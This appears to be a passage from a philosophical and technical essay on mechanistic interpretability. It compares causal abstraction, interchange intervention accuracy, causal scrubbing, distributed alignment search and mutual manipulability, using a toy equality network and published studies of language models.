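Their own measure avoids this. Suppose someone flips a coin to choose one of two models, draws a result from it, and shows us only the result. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average amount of information, in bits, that this result gives us about the coin. It is 0 if the models give the same distribution and 1 if their results never overlap. Rischel and Weichwald take its square root, which behaves like a distance, and define the error as the largest distance under any high-level intervention. They prove that the error of two steps combined is at most the sum of their separate errors. For the air conditioners, the steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37. *Jointly Learning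 Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) uses the same kind of worst-case error and calls an abstraction consistent if the error is zero.

Distances like those Beckers and colleagues use do not always simply add up. If an approximation comes before an abstraction, the error can grow, because τ may map nearby states to states that are farther apart. For example, 39 and 40 differ by 1, but rounding them down to the nearest ten gives 30 and 40, which differ by 10.

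Rischel and Weichwald also object that choosing a distance forces a researcher who has just invented some high-level variables to decide at once how much each of them matters. They add that if the researcher already knows what the model is for, it makes more sense to test it on that task than to compare it with another model. These objections are fair, but their alternative ignores the size of errors. In the rounding example, with numbers from 0 to 99 and random last digits, the high-level model always gives 30 for 10 + 20, while the low-level model gives 30 in 55% of cases and 40 in the rest. The Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.52, and it would be the same if the wrong answer were 4,000 instead of 40.

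| Way of scoring the rounded sums | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean distance | 4.5 |
| Largest distance | 10 |
| Chance of an error of 10 or more | 45% |
| Share of exact matches, as in IIA | 55% |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.52 |

Which of these measures to report depends on what the abstraction is for. I would report the largest distance for a safety margin, but for a yes-or-no task the share of matches is usually the only measure that distinguishes good mappings from bad ones.

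### What a bad mapping scores

An IIA of 62.5% is only 12.5 points above what a useless cell would score. Suppose we test a cell that does nothing, such as a unit with no connection to the next layer, as the cell for B₁. Swapping in its value from another input leaves the network's answer to the base input unchanged. The circuit's answer stays the same only if B₁ has the same value on both inputs. With inputs of 0 and 1, this is true of half of all pairs, so the cell scores 50%.

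The opposite mistake is to use the whole first hidden layer as the cell for B₁. The network then gives its answer to the source input. This matches the circuit's answer only if B₂ has the same value on both inputs, which again happens half the time.

In the larger, three-shape version of the task, a pair matches with probability 1/3 and differs with probability 2/3. For two inputs, the chance that the pair matches in both or differs in both is 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9, so both useless mappings score about 56%. With ten shapes they would score 82%, because 90% of pairs would differ.

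| Base and source inputs tested, three shapes | Idle cell | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5/9 | 5/9 |
| Only those that differ in B₁ | 0 | 5/9 |
| Only those that differ in both B₁ and B₂ | 0 | 0 |

Testing only pairs of inputs that differ in B₁ exposes the idle cell but not the whole-layer swap, since the two inputs still agree on B₂ in 5/9 of cases. To expose both, the inputs must also differ in B₂. The circuit's answer after the swap then differs from its answers to both original inputs, so the network can't get it right by repeating either one. Even on these inputs, a swap that made the network answer at random would score 50%.

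### Failures that an average conceals

Whether K₃ fails depends on the base input. When only the second pair differs in the base input, every swap gives the right answer. On all other base inputs, the swap fails whenever it changes B₁. The IIA is 100% for the first kind of base input and 50% for the other three kinds, which averages to 62.5%. A researcher could get any score from 0% to 100% for the same mapping by choosing which inputs to test.

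IIA also doesn't measure how well a mapping fits intermediate variables that don't affect the output. Suppose we add a variable D to the equality circuit that is 1 when A₁ and A₃ are both 1, and that nothing else depends on. We use a spare unit in the network as its cell. The unit computes ReLU(X₁ − X₂) and has no connection to the next layer. Swapping D never changes the circuit's answer, and swapping the unit never changes the network's, so the IIA is 100%. But the unit is 1 on both (1,0,0,0) and (1,0,1,0), while D is 0 on the first and 1 on the second. No function can map the unit's value to D's, so the mapping fails the commuting condition.

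Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for the pattern behind an imperfect score. They link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, then search for large groups, called buckets, in which at least 98% of the possible links exist. They train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to. The 2021 study of BERT also searched for groups of mutually swappable examples, but Li and colleagues use the groups to improve the hypothesis.

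Their first test is a small GPT-2 model that reads six tokens, numbered 0 to 5. The right answer is "true" if tokens 2 and 4 differ and tokens 0 and 5 differ, or if tokens 1 and 3 match. They began with a deliberately crude hypothesis with one variable, the final answer, and found a cell with an IIA of about 78%. In the main bucket, tokens 2 and 4 matched or tokens 0 and 5 did, so the answer depended only on whether tokens 1 and 3 matched. This suggests that the cell carries only whether tokens 1 and 3 match. The score fits that interpretation. If the three comparisons are independent and each is true half the time, such a cell would score 81%, and an idle cell would score 53%.

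Repeating the procedure revealed the remaining intermediate variables. It also showed that the model follows the rule in the form just given, not in an equivalent form that combines the comparisons in a different order.

In the second test, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct was given ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who filled a certain container. The hypothesis was that the model finds the position of the right sentence and looks up the name there. Only 24% of pairs of inputs were swappable in both directions. The main bucket mostly held questions about the first three sentences or the last one. When Li and colleagues sorted new inputs by sentence position, the IIA within the bucket was 90%. Sorting them with a classifier based on features of the model's activations raised it to 98%. An idle cell would score about 25% if the four positions were equally common. The hypothesis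 therefore works well for sentences near the start or end of the list and poorly for those in the middle.

The third test, on Llama-3.1-8B, gave a weaker result. The cell was supposed to hold the language people speak in a given city, and its overall IIA was only 14.3%. The method found one bucket of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. But a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so a cell that had no effect on the answer would also score well in these buckets. Li and colleagues conclude that the cell doesn't represent language in general.

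K₃ has the same problem in a simpler form. Its 16 inputs fall into two perfect buckets, one where the first pair matches and one where it differs, because no swap within either bucket changes B₁. An idle cell would produce the same buckets. A high score within a bucket therefore means little unless, as in the BERT study, some of the swaps have to change the algorithm's answer.

### Confidence in a measured score

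Researchers can run every possible test on the equality network, but a language model has too many inputs for that, so they estimate IIA from a sample. They often check the results as they go, stop when the score seems stable, or search for failures. Ordinary margins of error are valid only if they do none of these things.

In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) proposes margins that allow for it. The researcher first states the distribution of inputs and the distribution of interventions that the score is about. The method then gives a confidence interval after every test, with a 95% probability that all of these intervals contain the true score, so the researcher can safely stop at any point. The simplest version gives a wider margin. After 5,000 tests, it is 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for a researcher who fixed the number of tests in advance and looked only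 once.

A second version is based on betting. For each possible value of the true score, an imaginary gambler bets against that value as the results come in. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20, so the method rules out any value for which the gambler reaches that multiple. This version needs far fewer tests when results vary little.

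The researcher may also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting the results. If the researcher tests a kind of intervention twice as often as it occurs in the stated distribution, each of those results counts half as much.

Asiaee tried the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The high-level models were compressed versions of the network that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test replaced the values of a random selection of these units with their values on another image, then checked whether the original and compressed networks still agreed.

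| How the compressed network was made | Agreement, 10% chance of swapping each unit | Agreement, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merge units using learned formulas | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keep random units | 95.4% | 52.1% |

With the milder swaps, the betting version needed 64 tests to establish that the first model's agreement was at least 90%, while the simple version needed 1,141. Concentrating on likely failures roughly doubled the number of tests, from 64 to 131. With the heavier swaps, no model reached 90% agreement.

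The difference between the two columns is much larger than any of the margins of error. A precise estimate of agreement under mild swaps doesn't show how much agreement there is under heavier ones, and Asiaee recommends reporting results for several distributions. The method also doesn't test whether the chosen score measures the right thing, and would certify a score of 50% for an idle cell just as it would certify 99% for a good one.

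### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, scores a hypothesis by making only replacements that should change nothing if the hypothesis is right. It does not intervene on the high-level model. To test the original mapping of the equality network, we replace the cell for B₁ with its values from another input on which B₁ is the same, and do likewise for B₂. The network still answers all 16 inputs correctly.

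Variables that the hypothesis leaves out get values from a random input. If K₃ and K₄ take their values from inputs that match the base on B₁ and B₂, and K₁ and K₂ take theirs from one random input, the network's accuracy falls from 100% to 62.5%, which is evidence against the rival mapping. The mapping's IIA also happens to be 62.5%, but the two scores measure different things and can differ.

Causal scrubbing can be stricter than IIA because it gives a component a separate copy for each path through which it affects the output. Each copy can take its value from a different input, producing combinations that swaps in the original network cannot. Causal scrubbing can also be more lenient. If a hypothesis treats every detail of every activation as important, no replacement it permits changes anything, so it passes perfectly even though it explains nothing. The method also compares average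 results before and after the replacements, so a loss on some inputs can cancel a gain on others.

### Wrong hypothesis or misrepresentation

When a score falls short of 100%, the hypothesis may be wrong, or the network may be carrying out the right algorithm and sometimes making mistakes. The second possibility requires that a part of the network can represent something incorrectly. Geiger and colleagues use three criteria from Jacqueline Harding, one of the paper's authors, for when a part R represents a property P:

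- Information: R carries information about P.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: R can be wrong about P.

In the equality circuit, B₂ meets all three. It normally indicates whether the two objects in the second pair are the same, C depends on it, and setting it to 0 when the objects are identical makes both B₂ and the answer wrong.

We can see the difference between the two kinds of failure by damaging the equality network so that H₂ is always 0. A first pair of (0,1) then produces the same activations as a matching pair, and the network gives the wrong answer on the four inputs that begin with it. The IIA for B₁ is 75%, and all the failures come from source inputs that begin with (0,1). The cell still carries information about the first pair, and the network uses that information, but the cell is wrong about (0,1), so it seems natural to say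 that the network misclassifies (0,1) as a match.

K₃, by contrast, fails because the mapping is wrong. It is correct about the first pair on all 16 inputs, and the undamaged network answers all of them correctly, so errors can't explain the failure. K₃ meets the first criterion but largely fails the second, because the network mostly gets information about the first pair by another route.

Where the failures occur can therefore help separate the two cases. If the same source inputs cause failures whichever base input receives their values, and the network also gets those source inputs wrong in ordinary runs, misrepresentation is a plausible explanation. Li and colleagues remove inputs that the model answers incorrectly before they test a hypothesis. Doing this for the damaged network would raise the IIA for B₁ from 75% to 100%.

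However, another algorithm fits the damaged network perfectly. It replaces B₁ with a variable that is 0 for (1,0) and 1 for every other first pair. Geiger and colleagues accept that, strictly speaking, a network implements the algorithm that matches it perfectly, mistakes included. On that view, the damaged network never misrepresents anything, because it correctly carries out a slightly odd algorithm.

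They give two reasons why the original algorithm might still be the better explanation. The larger system might tend to correct the wrong answers, or the original algorithm might be simpler and so more useful for prediction. Neither reason helps much with the damaged network. Its weights are fixed, so nothing will correct it, and the odd algorithm is about as simple as the original and correctly predicts four more of its answers. The original algorithm is still needed to describe those four answers as mistakes, but this is a reason to use it as a standard for judging the network and is weaker evidence that the network implements it.

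## Distributed representations and localizable parts

The equality network is easy to map because its designers gave each comparison its own neurons. Training usually produces a network that spreads each piece of information over many neurons and uses each neuron for several pieces. Researchers can still test whether such a network implements an algorithm if they first describe its activations with different variables, which are directions in the space of activations. But a mechanist may doubt that a direction is a part of the network.

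### Decomposition and localization

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described two strategies that scientists use to find mechanisms. Decomposition breaks a system's behaviour into simpler operations, and localization assigns each operation to a component. In the equality task, decomposition yields three comparisons, and localization assigns the comparison of the first pair to H₁ and H₂. Localization matters because many decompositions fit the same behaviour, and finding a component that performs an operation is evidence that the system performs that operation.

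In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) set a similar goal for research on language models, which is to link particular components and activation patterns to specific capacities, such as translation.

Single neurons are poor candidates for such components because many are polysemantic, meaning they help represent several concepts. Researchers had already learned this in the 1980s, as Geiger and colleagues point out. Geoffrey Hinton and his co-authors described the shared, overlapping encodings that training tends to produce, and Paul Smolensky argued that networks represent concepts by patterns of activity across neurons.

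If a layer has two neurons, we can draw its state as a point on graph paper, with one neuron's activation on each axis. A pattern of activity is then a direction, which may run along an axis or at an angle to both. The same geometry applies to a layer with thousands of neurons, which has one axis for each neuron.

### A rotation by 20 degrees

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small network that outputs 1 if its two input bits, P and Q, are both 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. Between input and output it has two units:

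- N₁ = 0.940P + 0.342Q
- N₂ = −0.342P + 0.940Q

The coefficients are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the two units together store the point (P, Q) in a coordinate system whose axes are tilted by 20 degrees. The weighted sum 1.282N₁ + 0.598N₂ undoes the tilt and equals P + Q. The output is 1 if this sum is 2.

| P, Q | N₁ | N₂ | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
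| 1, 0 | 0.940 | −0.342 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.342 | 0.940 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1.282 | 0.598 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose our algorithm stores P in one variable and Q in another, then checks whether both are 1. N₁ depends mostly on P, so we try N₁ as the cell for P and N₂ as the cell for Q. We take the base input (0,1) and replace N₁ with its value on the source input (1,1). The algorithm now has P = 1 and Q = 1, so it outputs 1. In the network, N₁ is 1.282 and N₂ is still 0.940, and the weighted sum is about 1.64 + 0.56 = 2.20. This is not 2, so the network outputs 0.

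The swap fails because changing P from 0 to 1 should also have lowered N₂ to 0.598. The network and the algorithm give the same output on 13 of the 16 pairs of base and source, an IIA of 81%, but a cell with no effect on the output would score 75%. Of the four pairs where the algorithm outputs 1, the network also outputs 1 on only one, where base and source are both (1,1) and the swap changes nothing. Using N₂ for P and N₁ for Q doesn't work either.

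A network can fail this test even if it uses a threshold instead of requiring a sum of exactly 2. A threshold of 1.5 would have let the previous network pass with its sum of 2.20, but *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a network with a threshold that still fails. It adds two similarly tilted units and answers "yes" if the total exceeds 1.8. The same swap gives 0.598 + 0.940 = 1.54, so the network answers "no".

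Now we turn the axes back before we swap anything. We describe the layer with two new variables:

- R₁ = 0.940N₁ − 0.342N₂
- R₂ = 0.342N₁ + 0.940N₂

Algebra shows that R₁ = P and R₂ = Q. The base has R = (0,1) and the source has R = (1,1). Copying R₁ from the source gives (1,1), which corresponds to N₁ = 1.282 and N₂ = 0.598. The weighted sum is 2 and the network outputs 1, as the algorithm does. With R₁ as the cell for P, all 16 swaps succeed.

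### Translation and abstraction-under-translation

Replacing N₁ and N₂ with R₁ and R₂ is a translation, a reversible change of the variables we use to describe a network. Every state in the old variables corresponds to exactly one state in the new ones, so a translation loses no information, unlike the merging and forgetting in constructive abstraction. The functions change along with the variables, so in the new description the network copies P and Q into R₁ and R₂ and checks whether they add up to 2.

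Geiger and colleagues prove that a translation is always an exact transformation. Each hard intervention on a new variable has a counterpart in the old variables: compute the old variables as usual, translate them, overwrite the chosen new variable, and translate back. If the overwriting value comes from a run on another input, this is a distributed interchange intervention. When the translation is a rotation, a researcher carries it out in four steps:

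1. Run the network on the base and source inputs and record the layer's activations.
2. Rotate both sets of activations.
3. Copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base.
4. Rotate the result back and let the base run continue.

For a single direction, given by a row of numbers u of length 1, the steps reduce to one formula:

new activations = base activations + (s − b) × u

Here s and b are the positions of the source and base activations along u. For R₁ in the example, u is (0.940, −0.342), s is 1 and b is 0, so the intervention adds 0.940 to N₁ and subtracts 0.342 from N₂. Both units still depend on Q, so the intervention does not fix either one at a constant.

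Given a class of translations, an algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of the network after some translation in the class. Geiger and colleagues propose this as the definition of implementation in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The class might contain only rotations, all reversible linear functions, or all reversible functions. The choice matters because if the class had no limit, nearly every network would implement every algorithm for its task.

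### Learning the rotation

In the example we knew the angle in advance. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds a rotation for a trained network. The researcher freezes the network's weights, picks a layer, and decides how many dimensions of the rotated layer to give each of the algorithm's variables. The search starts from some rotation and repeats three steps:

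1. Choose base and source inputs, and run the algorithm with the corresponding interchange intervention to get a target answer.
2. Run the network with the distributed interchange intervention and measure how far its output is from the target.
3. Change the rotation slightly so as to reduce this error.

The last step adjusts the rotation by gradient descent, the method also used to train the network, but leaves the network's weights fixed. The researcher then reports the IIA for the best rotation.

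The main test used a network trained on the equality task. Its inputs were random vectors, one for each object, and it answered perfectly even for vectors that were not in its training data. The table shows how well the researchers could locate the two comparisons, B₁ and B₂, in its first hidden layer.

| Cells for B₁ and B₂ | IIA |
|---|---|
| Learned rotation of 16 neurons, one dimension each | 88% |
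| Learned rotation of 16 neurons, two dimensions each | 97% |
| Learned rotation of 16 neurons, eight dimensions each | 100% |
| Groups of neurons closest to a learned rotation | 73% |
| Best groups in a search over neurons | 60% |

The scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the data used to learn the rotation, so they may overstate how well the method works. In the third layer, the learned rotations scored no higher than 53%, which suggests that the network has already combined the two comparisons by that layer.

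The failed search over neurons is weaker evidence than it looks, because it tried only blocks of neighbouring neurons and missed the groups that scored 73%. There are about 43 million ways to divide 16 neurons among two cells and a remainder, so a better grouping may exist. Still, the gap between 73% and 100% makes it unlikely that the network keeps its comparisons in separate neurons.

Geiger and colleagues also tested whether the cell they had found for B₁ merely stored the objects for the network to compare later. They searched within the cell for a second rotation that would isolate the identity of the first object, but the IIA stayed at about 50%. The cell therefore seems to hold the result of the comparison.

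BERT gave the opposite result. The researchers trained it to judge sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", with or without a negation. In the ninth layer they found a cell for whether one word entails the other, with an IIA of 100%. But they could split this cell into two smaller ones for the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 98%. So despite the perfect score, BERT had only brought the two words together there and had not yet compared them.

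Later versions leave fewer choices to the researcher. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced *Boundless* distributed alignment search, which also learns how many dimensions each variable needs, and applied it to the language model Alpaca. Feucht and colleagues learn only the few directions that make up a cell, rather than a rotation of the whole layer. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) observe that the search uses only the algorithm's answers after a swap, not its internal steps. They replace the algorithm with a list of possible answers and a rule for which answer a swap should produce. On the benchmark for finding cells, this did about as well as the usual method. A successful search for one variable therefore commits us to very little about the rest of the algorithm.

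None of these methods rules out false positives. The search raised interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) even in very wide networks with random weights, which cannot do the equality task.

### Whether a direction is a part

A mechanist could object that R₁ is not a part of the small network because parts have locations. We can point to N₁ and delete it without changing N₂, but any change to R₁ changes both units. R₁ and R₂ also consist of the same two units, whereas a worm's neuron and its muscle are different pieces of the worm. And we could have tilted the axes by any other angle and described the layer just as completely, so if R₁ is a part, a layer of two units seems to have infinitely many parts.

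The worry about axes is the easiest to answer, because only R₁ passes all 16 tests when we try every direction in the layer as the cell for P. The direction halfway between R₁ and R₂, for example, passes when we swap from (1,1) into (0,1) but fails when we swap from (1,0) into (1,1). The weights on either side of the layer, rather than the researcher, determine which direction works.

The demand for a location is harder to assess. An artificial neuron is one number in a list, not a physical object with its own place in the computer. Mechanists also often identify components by what they do, so it would be odd to reject R₁ just because we have to calculate it from two numbers. But neurons are not an arbitrary way to divide up a layer with ReLU, since ReLU acts on each neuron separately. The small network has no ReLU, so its neurons seem less special than most.

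Craver's criterion suggests a compromise, because it applies to X's φ-ing, a thing together with its activity. We can take X to be the pair of units and φ to be the change in their joint state along R₁. X then has a location, and change along R₂ is its second activity. We have then traced both bits to the layer but not to different parts of it, so we lose the separate place for each operation that localization was meant to provide.

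Another reply comes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who argued in 2007 that the vehicles of representation, the things in a system that carry content, can be quite abstract. According to Geiger and colleagues, he suggests that they could be sets of points in the activation space of a group of neurons. In the example, the vehicle for "P is 1" would be the set of states in which R₁ = 1, including (0.940, −0.342) and (1.282, 0.598). This is a sensible account of representation, but it doesn't turn directions into parts, because a state of a system, such as a door's being open, is not one of its components.

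Some translations need vehicles that are more abstract still. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that solves the equality task in an odd way:

- D₁ = same(A₁, A₂)
- D₂ = same(same(A₁, A₂), same(A₃, A₄))
- C = D₂

D₁ is a sterile effect here, because it correctly indicates whether the first pair matches but nothing depends on it. Yet defining B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = same(D₁, D₂) translates this circuit into the equality circuit. Setting B₁ to 1 then means fixing D₁ at 1 and also replacing the function for D₂ with same(A₃, A₄). No set of states can serve as the vehicle, so Geiger and colleagues identify it by the operation itself. They are inclined to accept even this as implementation, though they grant that it may not be a good explanation. For a mechanist it is a warning, because the operation on "B₁" gets its effect by rewriting D₂, while D₁, the component that carries the information, contributes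 nothing to that effect.

Geiger and colleagues' more general test is whether we can intervene on the candidates separately. They call variables modular features if a translation gives access to them and the interventions on them form an intervention algebra. R₁ and R₂ qualify. Setting R₁ to 1 and R₂ to 0, in either order, puts the units at (0.940, −0.342). R₁ and N₁ do not qualify as a pair, because the order matters. Starting from the input (0,1), setting R₁ to 1 and then N₁ to 0 puts the units at (0, 0.598), while the opposite order puts them at (1.242, 0.488). We therefore have to choose a set of directions that we can change independently, rather than treat the layer as having infinitely many parts at once.

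We cannot use modularity to choose between the sets, because N₁ and N₂ pass the test too, as does every other pair of perpendicular directions. The only reason to prefer R₁ and R₂ is that they agree with an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues accept this and treat each way of dividing up a network as an empirical hypothesis. This reverses the usual order in biology, where anatomists had identified the hippocampus long before anyone knew what it did. I think it is fair to call R₁ a functional part, as long as nobody concludes that removing some piece of the network would eliminate P and nothing else.

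Even functional parts may be only roughly separate. A layer of 64 neurons can have at most 64 perpendicular directions, and Muratore and Mathis note that a language model's activations probably carry more variables than they have dimensions. If so, some of the variables' directions must overlap. When two directions are 80 degrees apart, moving the state by 1 along one also moves it by 0.17 along the other. But *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) reports that in a simplified model of such a network, intervening on one direction distorts the output only slightly when the directions are almost perpendicular.

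### Onion representations

A rotation can only find variables that have their own directions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found networks that store information differently. They trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a single row of activations, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. Networks of every size tested learned the task, with accuracies from 95% to 100%.

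The researchers used a version of distributed alignment search to look for a separate set of directions, first for each position in the sequence and then for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The table shows how often the network produced the expected sequence after an intervention.

| Units in the network | Directions for single tokens | Directions for pairs of tokens | Onion intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
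| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The small networks represent each symbol by one direction, whatever its position, and encode the position by scale. The first token makes the largest contribution to the activations, and each later token makes a smaller one than the token before it. To replace the second token, the onion intervention subtracts the old symbol's vector and adds the new one's, both at the scale for the second position. Similarly, we can change the 7 in 472 to a 0 by subtracting 70. The network decodes the sequence by "peeling", which means it outputs the token with the largest contribution, removes that contribution, and goes on to the next.

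This onion encoding needs only 30 directions. Giving every symbol in every position its own direction would take nearly 300, far more than 64 units can keep separate.

The linear search could have failed because it does not work on small networks. Csordás and colleagues checked this by using it on networks of the same size that did not receive their own outputs back as inputs, and it succeeded. The onion intervention's success is less informative on its own, since the intervention also works on the largest networks, which do have a set of directions for each position. The failure of the linear search and the success of the onion intervention together support a non-linear encoding in the small networks.

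Onion representations are a counterexample to the view that directions are always enough, but not to abstraction-under-translation. A reversible non-linear function can separate the layers, at least approximately, so researchers can still change one token without changing the others. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) accordingly describes distributed alignment search with any learnable reversible function, and reserves some dimensions for activity that does not affect behaviour.

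It is less clear whether large language models use such encodings. An onion works only if the network reads its contents in order, which suits a task like repeating a list better than most uses of language. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large models might still need similar encodings, because they have to fit many features into limited space. Geiger and colleagues wrote that they knew of no causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. Curved arrangements like the circle of months don't count as non-linear in this sense, because a circle lies in a plane, and two directions are enough to define a plane.

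Apparent exceptions can also disappear when researchers redefine the variable. A small model trained on the board game Othello seemed to encode the board non-linearly when researchers looked for whether each piece was black or white. Neel Nanda and colleagues looked instead for whether each piece belonged to the player about to move, and easily found directions for it.

*Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) reports hints of non-linear structure in language models with one billion and seven billion parameters. When the researchers patched two layers at the same time, the effects did not combine linearly. The models' representations of eight kinds of instruction also formed clusters that straight lines could not separate on a two-dimensional plot. Neither finding shows that the models represent a variable non-linearly. In a network with non-linear functions, the effects of two patches often combine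 non-linearly even if every variable has its own direction. Clusters that straight lines cannot separate in two dimensions may also be easy to separate in thousands of dimensions.

Researchers working on large models mostly still search for directions. Muratore and Mathis deliberately use only linear maps, because a successful test reveals less about the network when the map can be more complicated.

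## What the mapping requirement adds to mutual manipulability

Interpretability researchers often treat causal abstraction as a stricter standard than experiments on single components. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper about whether a network has only one mechanistic explanation, recommends exploring "stricter criteria based on causal abstraction". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists three tests: whether removing a component makes a behaviour disappear (necessity), whether the behaviour occurs when only that component is active (sufficiency), and whether a description of the component, such as "this head implements copying", is correct (causal abstraction).

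The tests for necessity and sufficiency closely resemble the inhibition and excitation experiments of MIE. The comparison below applies the definitions of both standards to the equality network to identify what the test of the description adds. It is original analysis except where a source is named.

| | Mutual manipulability and MIE | Exact constructive abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher proposes | a part and a behaviour | an algorithm, a cell for each of its variables, and a translation of the cells' values |
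| The experiments must show | that some changes to the part change the behaviour, and that the part changes when the behaviour occurs | that every allowed intervention has the result the algorithm predicts |
| Success supports | the part belongs to the mechanism | the cell plays the role of the variable |
| Failure supports | nothing definite, unless the tests fail in both directions | this mapping is wrong |

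### What a cell encodes

H₁ and H₂, the cell for B₁, easily pass the mutual manipulability test. Their values change when the first pair changes from matching to different, and swapping them between inputs changes the network's answer in 128 of the 256 base-source pairs.

Suppose two researchers accept these results but disagree about what the cell encodes. One thinks it encodes whether the first pair is equal. The other thinks it encodes the value of the first object, which a later step compares with the second. As an algorithm, the second researcher's hypothesis is:

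- V = A₁
- C = same(same(V, A₂), same(A₃, A₄))

Both hypotheses predict that the cell varies with the input and that changing the cell can change the answer, so mutual manipulability can't distinguish them, but an interchange intervention can. With the base input (0,0,0,0) and the source input (1,1,0,0), the cell holds (0,0) on both, so the swap changes nothing and the network still outputs "yes". The equality circuit also outputs "yes", because B₁ is 1 on both inputs. But in the other algorithm, V changes from 0 to 1 while A₂ stays at 0, so the answer becomes "no".

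After the swap, the network's answer depends on whether the source's first two objects match. The second researcher's algorithm compares the source's first object with the base's second, so its prediction agrees with the network's answer only when the second object is the same in both inputs, which is half the time. The IIA is therefore 100% for "the first pair is equal" and 50% for "the value of the first object", no better than for an idle cell.

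Craver's formulas can include this kind of information. They contain functions, f and g, for how the behaviour depends on the part and how the part depends on the behaviour. A researcher who worked out both functions for every background would know a lot about the part's role. But a part passes the test as long as some dependence exists, whatever its form.

Geiger and colleagues treat an ablation experiment as a test of a high-level model with three variables: the input, the output, and whether the researcher has removed a concept. Because this model has no variable for the concept's value, ablation can show whether a network uses a concept but not how.

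However, more than one description can pass the mapping test. A third researcher could say that the cell encodes which of the first two objects has the larger value, or that neither does. This variable has three values, and the answer depends only on whether it is "neither". This description also gets an IIA of 100%. It is more detailed than "the first pair is equal", and both are correct.

### Carrying the whole effect

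The equality circuit also specifies which routes the information can take. Craver and colleagues describe constitutive relevance as a kind of causal mediation, in which the input affects the output "partly or wholly" through the part. In the circuit, however, the first pair affects C only through B₁, so the cell for B₁ has to carry the whole effect.

H₁ and H₂ do this. If we hold both fixed, no change to the first pair can affect the answer, whatever the second pair is. K₁ carries only part of the effect. When X₁ changes from 0 to 1 on the input (0,0,1,0), the answer changes from "no" to "yes" while K₁ stays at 0. Both the cell and K₁ count as relevant under MIE, and this is correct, because a part can belong to a mechanism without being the only part that carries the effect. But a researcher who wants to control what the network does with the first pair needs to know which one carries the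 whole effect.

### What an exact abstraction entails

If causal abstraction is the stronger standard, a cell that passes its test should also pass the test of mutual manipulability. This is provable under three assumptions about a variable V in the algorithm:

- The algorithm is an exact constructive abstraction of the network.
- V matters to the output. That is, on some input a, setting V to v gives a different output from setting it to v′.
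- Ordinary inputs produce both v and v′.

The proof has two steps:

1. Take one input on which V is v and another on which V is v′. By the commuting condition, the cell's states on these inputs translate into v and v′. A function can't translate one state into two values, so the states must differ. Call them h and h′. The cell therefore varies with the input.
2. Run the network on a, first with the cell held at h and then with it held at h′. By the commuting condition, the two outputs translate into the algorithm's outputs with V set to v and to v′. Those differ, so the network's outputs differ too. Changing the cell therefore changes the output.

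For B₁, we can use a = (0,0,0,0), h = (0,0) and h′ = (1,0). The network outputs "yes" with h and "no" with h′.

The third assumption excludes parts that never change. Suppose a network has a unit that always holds 1 and affects the output, and the algorithm has a variable that is always 1. The mapping might also translate a 0 in this unit, although no input produces it. Changing the unit would then change the output as the algorithm predicts, but the input would never change the unit, so the unit would be like the bicycle's bottom bracket. When Geiger and colleagues build a mapping for interchange interventions, they leave untranslated any state of a cell that no input produces, which excludes such cases.

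The result doesn't establish causal betweenness. Suppose an algorithm has two inputs, A and G. V is 1 only if both are 1, and the output is 1 only if V is 1 and G is 0. A network could match this algorithm exactly, and V would meet all three assumptions. But on ordinary inputs, V responds to A only when G is 1 and could affect the output only when G is 0, so the input never affects the output through V. The counterexample to MIE in Baumgartner and Casini's 2025 paper works the same way. At least anyone who reads the algorithm's two rules can see that the path through V is always blocked.

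In the ten-shape version of the equality task, a cell that does nothing has an IIA of 82%, so a high score short of 100% doesn't guarantee even that changing the cell ever changes the output.

### Inert neurons inside a cell and working neurons outside it

The proof applies to the cell as a whole, not to its individual neurons. Suppose we add the spare unit from the earlier sections, which duplicates H₁ but has no connection to the next layer. We put it in the cell for B₁ with H₁ and H₂, and translate (0,0,0) as 1 and both (1,0,1) and (0,1,0) as 0. Every swap has the same result as before, so the IIA is still 100%. The abstraction is still exact, although the cell now includes a unit that affects nothing. Even a unit with the wrong information, such as one that records X₃, could be in the cell for B₁ without lowering the IIA if the translation ignored it.

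Mutual manipulability has the same weakness if the researcher tests the units as a group, since the group of three passes. But the researcher can also test the spare unit alone, and it then fails the bottom-up test. Causal abstraction doesn't require this experiment, because setting only part of a cell has no counterpart in the algorithm.

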